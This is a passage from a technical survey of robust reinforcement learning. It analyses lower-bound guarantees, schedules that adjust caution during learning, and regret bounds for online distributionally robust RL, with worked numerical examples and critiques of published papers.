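The first term on the right is the regularised value of $\pi$. An adversary on the edge of the ball therefore lowers the value by exactly $\alpha\epsilon$, whatever the Q-values are. In the running example, with $\alpha=4.55$ and a radius of 0.1, the expected Q-value falls by 1.57, but the entropy bonus rises by 1.11 because the adversarial policy is more random, so the net loss is 0.455. A state with Q-values of 8 and 7.99 loses the same 0.455, even though its actions differ by only 0.01.

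For $m=1$, this version is ordinary soft Q-learning with a penalty of $\alpha C\,n(s)^{-\eta}$ for states with few visits. The penalty is linear in the radius, so the published rate of $N^{-\eta}$ is correct here, and the limit is the regularised optimum. But the agent no longer favours states where a bad choice of action does little harm, which was the main attraction of the operator. Evaluating with the entropy of the agent's own policy would restore that preference, but also the slower rate.

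The entropy bonus also undermines the safety guarantee, because the regularised value includes it as reward. In the one-state problem this value is 10.48, or 10.02 at a constant radius of 0.1. Both exceed the optimal return of 10 and are well above the policy's own return of 9. Geist and colleagues mention the KL divergence from the uniform policy as a regulariser, which avoids this problem because it is never negative. In this example it subtracts a further $\alpha\ln2$ per step and leaves the policy unchanged. The two values become 7.32 and 6.87, which are valid lower bounds.

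### What the lower bound covers

If the agent has evaluated its policy fully, without an entropy bonus and with correct Q-values, then $U^\pi_\epsilon$ is a valid lower bound on its expected return. Because the expectation averages over all outcomes, a high bound is compatible with rare disasters. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.99 and otherwise crashes the robot, for a reward of −100. Its expected reward is 0.98, so the agent will always choose it over a safe action worth 0.9. This policy is deterministic, so the adversary does not lower the estimate, and the bound of 0.98 per step is correct. Yet over a hundred such choices, the chance of at least one crash is 63%.

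If returns have a known maximum $G_{\max}$, Markov's inequality does turn the bound into a limit on low returns. For any level $g$ below the maximum,

$$\Pr(\text{return}\le g)\ \le\ \frac{G_{\max}-U^\pi_\epsilon}{G_{\max}-g}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a robust value of 7.43, the chance of a return of 2 or less is at most $2.57/8\approx 32\%$. This bound falls below 1% only if the robust value exceeds 9.92 out of a possible 10.

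A lower bound on return does not ensure that a policy satisfies constraints encoded as penalties, and no choice of radius for the ambiguity set can make up for a penalty that is too small. Suppose entering a forbidden zone incurs a penalty of 5 but opens a shortcut worth 12. A policy that enters the zone in every episode has an expected return of 7, so a lower bound of 7 on its return is correct even though the policy always violates the constraint.

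The algorithm switches to the new greedy policy in every round, however low that policy's robust value is, and does not use its lower bound to decide whether the policy is safe to run. An agent that must keep its expected return above a floor would need an additional rule, such as running a new policy only if its lower bound is above the floor and otherwise staying with a trusted baseline.

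## Changing the level of caution as data accumulate

The visit-count radius from the last section makes an agent less cautious in each state as it gains experience there. Other methods tie the level of caution to the total number of steps, the relative visit counts of actions, the novelty of a state or how much performance the agent currently loses by being robust. Some agents become bolder over time, while others become more cautious.

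### What fixed caution costs

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives one small example in which caution helps and another in which it keeps hurting performance indefinitely. Neither example specifies numerical values, so the figures here are one choice that meets their conditions, with $\gamma=0.9$.

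In the first example, a safe action earns 0.5 per step for as long as the agent repeats it. A risky action leads permanently either to a state that earns 1 per step or to one that loses 2 per step, and the agent estimates from its data that the good outcome has a 90% probability. The safe action is worth 5 and the risky one is worth $0.9\times9-0.1\times18=6.3$ on average. An agent that averages over the two possibilities chooses the risky action, and one time in ten it ends up 23 worse off than if it had chosen the safe one. A cautious agent that values each action at its 10% quantile chooses the safe action, and misses a gain of 4 if the risky one would have led to the good state.

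The second example adds a probing action. It earns nothing for one step but reveals whether a further action leads to a state that earns 1 per step or to one that earns nothing. In the bad case, the agent can go back to earning 0.5 per step. Probing therefore loses 0.5 in the bad case and gains 3.1 in the good case, which is 90% likely. The cautious agent still never probes. It evaluates the further action with its present beliefs, which give a 10% quantile of zero, and calculates that probing can only waste a step. It learns nothing from the safe action, so its beliefs and choice never change. Song and colleagues call this a "self-confirming trap". In the good case, the agent's regret (the gap between the best possible value and the value of its policy, summed over all steps) grows by 3.1 at every step.

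With a fixed radius, the values stay too low even with unlimited data. In the running example, where the policy takes an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth 0 otherwise, a radius of 0.1 keeps the state's value at 7.43 instead of 9. With a fixed confidence level, the set shrinks wherever new data come in. Even with this milder caution, the agent falls into the trap, because it never collects the data that would shrink the set.

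### A radius that shrinks with the number of steps

The February 2019 version of Smirnova and colleagues' paper uses the radius

$$\epsilon_n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of interactions so far and a smaller $\delta$ means more caution. The rate $1/n$ comes from asymptotic statistics, and the small-radius approximation explains it. A radius $\epsilon$ lowers a value by about $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ standard deviations, so here the penalty is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. If the noise is Gaussian, the average of $n$ samples exceeds the true mean by that much with probability at most $\delta$. The penalty therefore shrinks exactly as fast as the sampling error it guards against.

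By this standard, the radius of $n^{-1/2}$ in the later version shrinks too slowly. After 10,000 visits it still lowers the value in the running example by 0.45, while the $1/n$ schedule with $\delta=0.1$ lowers it by about 0.06. The standard error of the average is 0.03.

The later version counts visits to each state separately. In the earlier algorithm, $n$ counts all steps, so a state that the agent first reaches at step 10,000 starts with a radius of 0.00023, as if the agent knew it well. Smirnova and colleagues also acknowledge that a KL set has a guarantee only in the limit of infinite samples.

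More strangely, the agent in this version draws its actions from the adversarial policy. In the running example, at a radius of 0.1, it would take the bad action 26% of the time instead of 10%. Its expected return while learning would then equal the worst case, which is otherwise only a lower bound. The algorithm's lower limit on the adversarial temperature prevents the adversary from preferring bad actions, but still allows almost random behaviour. At the policy temperature of 0.01 used in the paper's experiment, if two actions differ in value by 0.05, ordinary soft Q-learning picks the better one 148 times as often as the other, while the strongest permitted adversary picks it only 1.05 times as often.

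As printed, the Q-value update is the same as in ordinary soft Q-learning, without the adversary. The adversary thus determines which actions the agent tries but does not make its values more pessimistic. The apparent schedule for caution therefore controls random exploration, with the most randomness at the start. On a physical robot, this would make early learning more dangerous. The more general algorithm in the same paper avoids this by collecting data with the agent's own policy and re-weighting them afterwards.

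The gridworld results from the section on the worst case over actions fit this reading. The agents trained without slips and were tested with them. Those with the smallest radii ($\delta=0.1$) did best and those with the largest ($\delta=0.001$) did worst, with $\delta=0.01$ in between. At any step the three radii differ by at most a factor of three, and all of them fall below 0.01 within the first 700 of 20,000 training steps. Smirnova and colleagues attribute the poor result at $\delta=0.001$ to excessive pessimism. A longer period of near-random behaviour is at least as likely a cause, and the interval for that setting (0.004 to 0.254) is so wide that the true difference could be small.

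The experiment also uses a schedule designed for sampling error but tests the agent on a grid where it can slip. More steps reduce sampling error, but training on a grid without slips provides no information about slipping. By the end of training the radius was about 0.0001 for $\delta=0.1$, which is too small to protect against a move that goes the wrong way 20% of the time. If the robust agent really did better in the test, the more likely reason is that its random actions had taken it to more of the states that an agent reaches by slipping.

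### A quantile instead of a minimum

Song and colleagues go back to uncertainty about transitions, but replace the minimum over a set of models with a quantile. Their agent keeps a Bayesian posterior for each state-action pair, which is a probability distribution over the next-state probabilities that the data leave possible. It starts with a count of 1 for every next state and adds 1 for each transition it observes. To update a value function $V$, the agent works out the expected next value under each possible model and takes the $\alpha$-quantile $\rho^\alpha$ of the results:

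$$(T_\alpha V)(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho^{\alpha}_{s,a}\Big(\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)\Big).$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, nine out of ten plausible models give a higher expected value than the one the agent uses. For $\alpha=0.9$, only one in ten does, so the agent is optimistic. The operator is monotone, and adding a constant to $V$ adds the same constant to the quantile, so the operator is a contraction, as the robust operators are.

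Suppose an action can lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the agent has seen nine good outcomes and one bad one. The 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the expected next value are 6.9, 8.5 and 9.5. After 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, the 10% and 90% quantiles are 8.5 and 9.3, so the same quantile level means much less caution once there are more data.

Their asymptotic theorem describes how fast the effect fades. Take a fixed policy $\pi$ with transition matrix $P_\pi$, and let it collect its own data. Write $n(s)$ for the number of visits to $s$, $\sigma(s)$ for the standard deviation of the next state's value, $z_\alpha$ for the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution, and $Z_s$ for independent standard normal variables. For large samples,

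$$V^\pi_\alpha-V^\pi\ \approx\ (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}u,\qquad u(s)=\frac{\gamma\,\sigma(s)}{\sqrt{n(s)}}\,\big(z_\alpha+Z_s\big).$$

The vector $u$ is the shift in one backup, and the inverse matrix adds up the discounted shifts along the agent's future path. The term with $Z_s$ is sampling error, which does not depend on $\alpha$. The term with $z_\alpha$ is deliberate caution or optimism. It is $-1.28$ standard errors at $\alpha=0.1$, zero at $\alpha=0.5$ and $+1.28$ at $\alpha=0.9$. At $\alpha=0.1$, a single backup is therefore too low about 90% of the time.

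A KL set of radius $\epsilon$ around the observed frequencies lowers the expectation by about $\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\sigma$, so a 10% quantile has nearly the same effect as a radius of $0.82/n$. An agent with a fixed quantile therefore already follows a $1/n$ schedule for the radius, without a separately designed schedule.

The theorem assumes that the policy keeps visiting every state in a fixed proportion of steps. In the self-confirming trap, the agent never tries the action that matters, so the assumption fails for that action and the agent never becomes less cautious about it.

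With finite samples, the agent has to use a stricter quantile in each backup, $1-0.9^{1/S}$ for $S$ states, to have a 90% posterior probability that the computed value is a lower bound in every state at once. With ten states this quantile is about 1%. The proof uses the monotonicity argument from the background section. If the backup under the true model is at least as high as the quantile backup in every state, the fixed point of the quantile operator is a lower bound on the policy's true value. The states are independent under the posterior, so the probability that this condition holds in every state is the product of the probabilities for the individual states.

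Song and colleagues use this operator in an adaptive method, described below, whose quantile never goes below 0.2 in their experiments. At a quantile of 0.2 with 16 states, the proposition guarantees a lower bound with probability only $0.8^{16}\approx2.8\%$, which is almost no formal guarantee. The real probability may be much higher, because the argument requires every backup to err on the low side, when it would be enough for the errors to cancel.

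### A schedule that ends in optimism

To escape the trap, Song and colleagues raise the quantile during learning. They divide time into pseudo-episodes, each of which ends after any step with probability $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$ one lasts ten steps on average. At the start of pseudo-episode $k$ the agent updates its posterior, computes a new policy and sets a level for each state-action pair:

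$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\{1-\delta\,r_k(s,a)\,g_k,\ \underline\alpha\},\qquad g_k=\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k}.$$

Here $r_k(s,a)$ is the pair's visit count divided by the average count (pairs with no visits count as having one), $\underline\alpha$ is a floor, and $\delta$ is now a sensitivity parameter instead of a confidence level. For $\delta=1$ and a floor of 0.2, the levels are:

| Pseudo-episode $k$ | $g_k$ | Tenth of average visits | Average visits | Ten times average visits |
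|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | – | 0.31 | – |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

In the first pseudo-episode every pair has the same count, so only one column applies. The agent at first becomes more cautious about a pair with average visits, because $g_k$ rises until $k=4$, and the pair's level stays at the floor from the second pseudo-episode to the 22nd. The level passes 0.5, where caution turns into optimism, at $k=121$, and by $k=10{,}000$ the agent values the pair by its most favourable plausible models.

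A rarely tried pair, by contrast, gets a level of 0.91 as early as the tenth pseudo-episode, when the agent has the least data on it. The cut-off in the theorem of Smirnova and colleagues also removed caution from states with few visits, but as a by-product of the proof, whereas here it is deliberate. The optimism works like an exploration bonus. Because the agent is optimistic about the actions it has tried least as soon as visit counts become uneven, "robust early, exploratory late" describes only the average pair.

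Song and colleagues prove that the Bayesian regret after $T$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt T\,\Big(\delta SA+\gamma\sqrt{SA\,\big(1-\ln(1-\underline\alpha)\big)}\Big)+H^3SA,$$

where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, apart from logarithmic factors and provided that $T\ge S^2A$. "Bayesian" means that the regret is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so the bound does not have to hold in each one. Since the total grows as $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall per step goes to zero, whereas in the trap it stays at 3.1.

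The proof relies on optimism. For each state-action pair, the chance that the quantile lies below the true expected value is at most $1-\alpha_k$. Relative visit counts average 1, so these chances add up to at most $\delta SA\,g_k$ over all pairs. If no quantile falls below its true value, the agent's values are at or above the optimal ones, so the agent either receives the return it expected or collects data that correct its estimates. Early caution enters the proof only as a failure of optimism, which contributes the term in $\delta$. The theorem therefore limits how much caution can hurt performance but does not show that caution helps.

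A second bound compares the policy with the most cautious one, measuring both by their values at the floor quantile. It also grows as $\sqrt T$, but without the term in $\delta$. This bound limits the total loss from reducing caution, but like the cumulative baseline requirement in the background section, it allows individual episodes to be very bad.

If $\delta=1/\sqrt{SA}$, the first bound matches the best known Bayesian rates in its dependence on $S$, $A$ and $T$. For a grid with 16 states and four actions, $\delta$ is then 0.125, and a pair with average visits would never drop below a level of 0.87. An agent with that setting is optimistic from the first step. The experiments used $\delta=10$ on such a grid, with $\gamma=0.8$ and 4,500 steps. The term in $\delta$ alone then exceeds a million, while the regret cannot exceed 22,500 if each step yields at most one unit of reward. The theory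 therefore supports only optimistic settings or extremely long runs, and evidence for early caution has to come from the experiments.

### RiverSwim and FrozenLake

RiverSwim tests persistence. The agent starts at the left end of a chain of six or ten states, where it can collect a small reward of 0.005 per step, and the large reward is at the right end. Song and colleagues compared their schedule with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one model from its posterior in each pseudo-episode and follows that model's best policy. Each result is an average of 100 runs.

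In the six-state chain, the agent with a fixed level of 0.1 stayed near the start and earned little more than the small reward, while the agent at 0.5 reached the right end more often. In the ten-state chain, the agents at all three fixed levels stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly linearly. The agent using the schedule had lower regret than posterior sampling in both chains and reached the right end sooner.

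A level of 0.5 is roughly neutral, so excessive caution does not explain the failure at ten states. The agent needed optimism to keep swimming. Because the comparison does not include a fixed level above 0.5, it does not show whether the schedule's early caution helped, hurt or had no effect.

In the FrozenLake test, an agent on a slippery four-by-four grid earns 1 each time it reaches the goal and is stuck for five steps on average when it falls into a hole. A shortcut moves the agent towards the goal when it works, but drops it into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, which the agent has to learn from experience. Posterior sampling did worst, with higher regret than the schedule and all three fixed levels of caution, because it sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked safe. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 was generally better than 0.5, while 0.1 could be worse than 0.3. Some caution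 therefore helped the agent learn the true optimum in this test, but too much increased its regret.

Song and colleagues also measured robustness during learning, using the value that the current policy exceeds with 90% posterior probability. The schedule generally scored highest. In the text, they compare its true regret with that of posterior sampling but not with that of the best fixed level, so the gain from changing the level of caution over time is less certain than the gain from having some caution.

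With the settings used in these experiments, $\delta=5$ in the six-state chain and $\delta=10$ elsewhere, a state-action pair with an average number of visits stays at the floor of 0.2 for the whole run. In FrozenLake, such a pair would leave the floor only after about 17,000 pseudo-episodes, and the run had about 900. By the end of that run, the agent was optimistic only about pairs with less than a fifth of the average visits. The agents became optimistic about neglected actions while staying cautious about familiar ones, and the fading of caution over time, which gives the method its name, had little effect.

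This also explains why a sensitivity test on FrozenLake without the shortcut gave similar final regrets of 297, 291 and 288 for $\delta$ values of 5, 10 and 15. In all three settings, the average pair stays at the floor. The test did not cover values of $\delta$ near 1, where time starts to matter, or near 0.125, where the regret bound is best.

Neither environment can produce a catastrophe, and the worst outcome in FrozenLake is a delay. Song and colleagues distinguish their aim from safe exploration because they address the risk of acting on unreliable estimates, not the risk that an action is itself dangerous. A schedule that becomes optimistic about the least-tried actions would be a poor choice where one bad action could destroy a robot.

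### Caution that grows during training

Other researchers have made agents more cautious as training goes on. Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used an agent that estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the mean. Such an agent can seek risk by ranking actions by the average of their highest quarter of returns, or avoid risk by using the lowest quarter. This risk comes mostly from randomness in the outcomes, which does not shrink as data accumulate.

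In one study, agents playing simulated battles between small teams of units from the computer game StarCraft began as risk-seeking and shifted linearly to either risk-neutral or risk-averse. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they had a higher final win rate than agents that held the same final risk attitude from the start. In one of the hardest scenarios, starting as risk-seeking raised the win rate from 4% to 52% for agents that ended neutral and from 0.2% to 61% for those that ended averse. Agents that stayed risk-seeking did not succeed in any scenario.

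The bold phase lasted at most 50,000 of 8 million training steps, and in the scenario where Oh and colleagues varied its length, a longer one did worse. The schedule also didn't make up for a final risk attitude that was wrong for the scenario. In one scenario, risk-averse agents never won, with or without the schedule, while risk-neutral agents with the schedule won 60% of their battles. Each result rests on only five runs, but the reasoning behind the schedule is simple. Losing a simulated battle does no harm, so the agent can be reckless while it finds out what is possible.

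Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, also increase caution over time, but their aim is a policy that still works when the real environment differs from the training simulator. They represent this difference with a KL set of transition models that has a target radius. Training at the target radius from the start can fail because the worst case is so bad that the agent finds no way to improve. They therefore use the radius as the difficulty level in a curriculum, starting with a small radius and increasing it as the agent learns to handle the current one.

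The speed depends on the price of robustness. Let $\beta$ be the multiplier in the dual formula for the worst case, which plays the role of $\lambda$ in the KL set over actions. Satheesh and colleagues show that when the radius grows slightly, the robust value falls at a rate of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $\bar\beta$. Their rule is, in slightly changed notation,

$$\epsilon_{t+1}=\epsilon_t+h\Big(2\kappa\,(\epsilon_{\text{target}}-\epsilon_t)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta_t\Big),$$

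with a step size $h$ and a pacing parameter $\kappa$. The first term pulls the radius up to the target, and the second holds it back while robustness is expensive.

Unless the multiplier is zero, the two terms balance at a radius $\gamma\bar\beta/\big(2\kappa(1-\gamma)\big)$ below the target. Because the multiplier scales with the rewards, doubling all rewards would roughly double this shortfall if $\kappa$ stayed the same. The convergence theorem includes the shortfall as an error that more training does not remove.

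The rule can also fail to raise the radius from a small starting value. For small radii the multiplier is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so the worst-case value falls fastest when the radius first increases from zero. Suppose every transition looked like the running example, with values of 10 and 0 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and take $\gamma=0.9$, a target of 1 and $\kappa=50$. At a radius of 0.1, the term that raises the radius is 90 and the multiplier term that lowers it is 79, so the radius rises and settles at about 0.62. At a radius of 0.01, the two terms are 99 and 213, so the radius falls back to zero. With the exact multiplier, a curriculum that starts at a very small radius might therefore never increase it. In practice a neural network estimates the multiplier, and its output need not follow this formula.

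Satheesh and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on four simulated walking and running robots with three learning algorithms. They reported returns 24.1% above those of the next best method, averaged over disturbances to the actions, the observations and the physics. In some cases, a fixed radius did worse than no robustness. When random actions replaced half of the commands to a one-legged hopping robot, an agent trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, scored 248 without robustness and 65 with a fixed radius of 1. It scored 182 with a radius that grew linearly to 1, and 291 with the adaptive rule. On a two-legged walker with the same disturbance, the linear schedule scored slightly higher than the adaptive rule, 293 to 282.

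These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the adaptive rule's advantage may come partly from finishing with less caution, not from better timing, because it can stop below the full radius of 1, where the fixed and linear schedules end. Second, the simulators are deterministic, as Satheesh and colleagues mention, and a KL set around a deterministic model contains only that model, so with exact calculation every radius would give the ordinary value. The differences between schedules must therefore come from errors in the network's estimate of $\beta$, which can act as an extra penalty on the values. The curriculum may well stabilise training, but the experiments do not show that it does so by preparing the agent for a worst case within the set.

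### Caution for unfamiliar states

The level of caution can also depend on the agent's current state instead of elapsed time. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, set it at each step according to how unfamiliar the state is. To measure this, they train one neural network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is small in states the agent has often seen and large in new ones. If $u$ is this error divided by its running average, the agent values each action by the mean of the worst fraction $e^{-u}$ of its returns. At a tenth of the average error it uses the worst 90%, which is nearly risk-neutral. At the average error it uses the worst 37%, and at three times the average it uses the worst 5%.

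This agent becomes less cautious over a training run, as it would with a visit-count radius, but becomes cautious again if the environment changes. It is most cautious about what it has tried least, the opposite of an agent following Song and colleagues' schedule. It can therefore fall into the self-confirming trap unless some other source of randomness makes it explore.

Schubert and colleagues argue that no fixed level is good enough. They trained an agent to cross a gap in a field of lava in a light south wind, then tested it in other winds. The best level was the worst 50% of returns in a strong south wind, the worst 10% in a north wind and the worst 90% in an east wind. In the east wind, the agent fell into the lava in 34% of episodes at the best level and 49% at the worst level. These gaps are weaker evidence than they look because each level had only 100 test episodes. If the episodes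 were independent, chance alone would spread the failure rates of ten equally good levels over about 15 percentage points at failure rates like these.

The locomotion experiments give stronger support for adapting the level. When friction and body mass changed between episodes, a four-legged robot did better with a fixed level of 25% than with 75%, while a hopping robot did better with 75%. The adaptive agent scored at least 14% more than every alternative on the four-legged robot. On the hopping robot, it did about as well as the best fixed level and learned three times as fast as a neutral agent. The method's practical attraction is that nobody had to know in advance which robot needed more caution.

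### Matching the schedule to the goal

The schedules run in different directions mainly because they serve different goals. Song and colleagues want the best policy for the environment in which the agent is learning. The only uncertainty that matters to them comes from limited data and disappears as data accumulate, so caution that outlasts it only makes the policy worse, and a period of optimism helps to fill the remaining gaps in the data. Satheesh and colleagues want a policy for an environment that the agent has not seen. More data from the simulator do not reduce the difference between simulator and reality, so training has to end with caution, and it starts without caution only to help the agent learn.

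The harm that mistakes do during learning matters as much. Oh and colleagues could start with reckless agents, and Satheesh and colleagues with almost no robustness, because the failures happened in simulation. A robot that learns on its own hardware has to be careful from the first step. If it must also work later on unfamiliar floors, its radius should shrink with experience but stay large enough to allow for those floors.

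## Exploring with robust values: regret and constraint violations

A robot that trains on one floor and later has to work on others must explore the training floor and find a policy for the worst floor in an uncertainty set. Much of the theory of robust MDPs assumes that the agent already has good data or can sample transitions from any state, which removes the exploration problem. In online robust reinforcement learning, the agent has only the experience it collects by acting.

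### Robust regret

The agent learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, each starting from $s_1$, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. It acts only in the training environment $P_0$. The uncertainty set is a ball of fixed radius $\epsilon$ around $P_0$, so the agent knows the radius but has to learn the centre. As before, $U^\pi$ is a policy's worst-case value over the set and $U^*$ is the highest worst-case value of any policy. If the agent runs policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its robust regret is

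$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(U^*(s_1)-U^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big).$$

Each term compares worst-case values, not rewards earned in training. But $P_0$ belongs to the set, so the expected return of $\pi_k$ in training is at least $U^{\pi_k}(s_1)$, and therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}V^{\pi_k}_{P_0}(s_1)\ \ge\ K\,U^*(s_1)-\text{Regret}(K).$$

A small robust regret thus guarantees a lower bound on the total return during training, but a large one does not imply that training went badly, as an example below shows.

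### A bonus on a pessimistic backup

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, combine exploration with a robust Bellman backup. Before each episode, the agent counts how often each action led to each next state and uses the frequencies $\hat p$ as its estimate of the training environment. It then works backwards from the last step, computing

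$$\overline Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{r(s,a)+\min_{p:\,D(p,\hat p)\le\epsilon}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\overline U_{h+1}(s')+b_h(s,a),\ H\Big\},\qquad \overline U_h(s)=\max_a\overline Q_h(s,a).$$

The bonus $b_h(s,a)$ shrinks as the agent tries action $a$ more often in state $s$. The agent runs the greedy policy for $\overline Q$ for one episode, adds the new transitions to its data and starts again.

The inner minimum is pessimistic and the bonus is optimistic, but they account for different unknowns. The minimum accounts for differences between the training and deployment environments. Training data cannot remove these differences, so the radius stays fixed. The bonus accounts for errors in $\hat p$, which shrink with more data.

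In the earlier example, with next states worth 10 and 0, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 lowers the expectation from 9 to 8. A 95% confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality gives a bonus of 3.9 after 10 visits, 1.2 after 100 and 0.4 after 1,000. Adding the bonus to the robust value and capping the result at 10 gives optimistic estimates of 10, 9.2 and 8.4, which approach the robust value of 8 rather than the ordinary value of 9.

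If the bonus is at least as large as the error in the robust expectation, backward induction gives $\overline U\ge U^*$. An episode's regret is then at most $\overline U(s_1)-U^{\pi_k}(s_1)$. Unrolling this gap one step at a time gives

$$U^*(s_1)-U^{\pi_k}(s_1)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb E_{P^-}\Big[\sum_{h}b_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $P^-$ is the worst model for $\pi_k$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, $P^-$ would be the training environment. Every episode with high regret would then take the agent through actions with large bonuses, and visiting them would shrink the bonuses. In the robust problem, the sum follows the path under the worst model, while the bonuses shrink only where the training environment takes the agent.

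### States that training never reaches

Lu and colleagues show with a small example that this mismatch can make learning impossible. A good state earns 1 per step and a bad state earns nothing. An episode has three steps and starts in the good state, where the agent always stays during training. From the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to return the agent to the good state, say with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1.

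With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case model sends the agent to the bad state with probability 0.1. No action leads to this state in training, so the agent cannot learn which action to take there, and a bonus for visiting it does not help. A wrong guess lowers the worst-case return by $0.1\times0.8=0.08$, so guessing lowers it by 0.04 per episode on average, no matter how long the agent trains. The agent still earns the maximum return of 3 in every training episode.

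Lu and colleagues prove that, on at least one of two such problems, every algorithm has a robust regret of at least order $\epsilon HK$. An agent that could sample transitions from any state would solve both problems easily. Lu and colleagues also find an error in an earlier proof by Dong and colleagues (2022), who had claimed regret of order $\sqrt K$ for training environments in which every transition is possible. Making the bad state reachable is not enough if it is very rare, because an agent that reaches it once in a million episodes needs about a million episodes to see it.

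How much this matters depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. The following table gives the highest probability of the bad state within a radius of 0.1. The chi-square divergence sums the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability.

| Probability in training | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 10% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
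| One in a thousand | 10.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

Suppose the agent loses one unit of reward in the bad state if it doesn't know what to do there. If the state has a one-in-a-million probability in training, the agent's regret over the million or so episodes before the first visit is about 100,000 for total variation, 12,000 for KL and 320 for chi-square. For comparison, $\sqrt K$ is 1,000.

The worst case in a chi-square ball raises a small probability $p$ to about $\sqrt{\epsilon p}$. Over $K = 1/p$ episodes, the regret is about $K\sqrt{\epsilon p} = \sqrt{\epsilon K}$, so rare states do not prevent regret of order $\sqrt K$. In a KL ball, the worst-case probability falls only logarithmically as $p$ shrinks, so the regret before the first visit grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

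### Bounds for finite problems

Lu and colleagues avoid their own hardness result by assuming that some state has a robust value of zero, such as the fallen state of a robot that cannot get up. In the worst model, the adversary moves as much probability as it can to this state, where the agent has nothing to learn because every policy earns nothing. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 5 with probability 0.1, an adversary with a radius of 0.1 moves 0.1 of the probability from the first state to the zero-value state. The expectation falls from 9.5 to 8.5, and all the remaining probability is on states that the agent can reach in training.

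An agent could satisfy this assumption by adding an imaginary state with a value of zero. Its robust values would still be lower bounds, but they would be more pessimistic because the adversary could shift probability to the imaginary state after every action.

*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) instead uses chi-square and KL sets, which never give weight to transitions that are impossible in training. An earlier algorithm, ORBIT, also covered these sets, but it assumed a limit on how much more often the agent visits any state under the worst model than in training. The 2025 paper drops that assumption. All the bounds below require a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$ and an sa-rectangular set, and they omit constants and logarithms.

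| Uncertainty set | Robust regret after $K$ episodes | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\epsilon\}\,H^2SAK}$ | Some state has a robust value of zero |
| Chi-square | $\sqrt{(1+\epsilon)\,H^4SAK}$ | None |
| KL | $\sqrt{e^{2H^2}H^4SAK/(P_{\min}\epsilon^2)}$ | Every possible transition has probability at least $P_{\min}$, and the multiplier in the dual formula stays above a positive constant |

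Under the total variation bound, the agent needs fewer episodes to learn when the radius $\epsilon$ is larger. At every step, the worst model can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\epsilon$, so the values of two states differ by at most $1/\epsilon$. With 100 steps and a radius of 0.1, the agent needs about a tenth as many episodes as in the ordinary problem to reach the same accuracy.

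The KL bound is too large to be useful in practice. Regret never exceeds $HK$, but with three steps, ten states and four actions, the bound falls below $HK$ only after more than 20 billion episodes, even before dividing by $P_{\min}\epsilon^2$. Given the calculation above, some dependence on the rarest transition seems unavoidable. It is unclear how strong that dependence must be, because the published lower bound is stated with $1-P_{\min}$ in the theorem but with $P_{\min}$ in the comparison table.

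In the chi-square result, either the printed bonus or the stated regret bound also needs correcting. The printed bonus contains a term of order $H^2S/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits, whereas the corresponding term in Lu and colleagues' bonus shrinks as $1/n$. Summed over all visits in the usual way, the printed term exceeds the stated regret bound by a factor of about $HS$ at a moderate radius. In experiments on a gambling game and FrozenLake, Ghosh and colleagues found that their algorithm had lower robust regret than ORBIT or a standard non-robust method, averaged over ten runs.

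### Larger problems

These bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for a robot that learns from camera images. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) replace the table of values with a class of functions, such as neural networks. After each episode, their agent keeps every candidate Q-function whose robust Bellman error on the data is close to the smallest achievable. It then runs the greedy policy of the candidate with the highest estimated return from the start state. This choice provides the optimism, replacing a bonus for each action. A second class of functions estimates the multipliers in the dual formula, so the agent doesn't have to solve for the worst case separately in every state.

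The regret is of order $HB\sqrt{dK}$, where $B$ bounds the loss used to fit the multipliers. The *robust Bellman–Eluder dimension* $d$ measures roughly how many times a new policy can expose Bellman errors that the data from earlier policies did not. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Applying the robust operator to a function in the class gives another function in the class.
- The second class approximates the multipliers well, and their loss is bounded.
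- Every model in the set allows only transitions that are possible in training, which rules out the two-state example.

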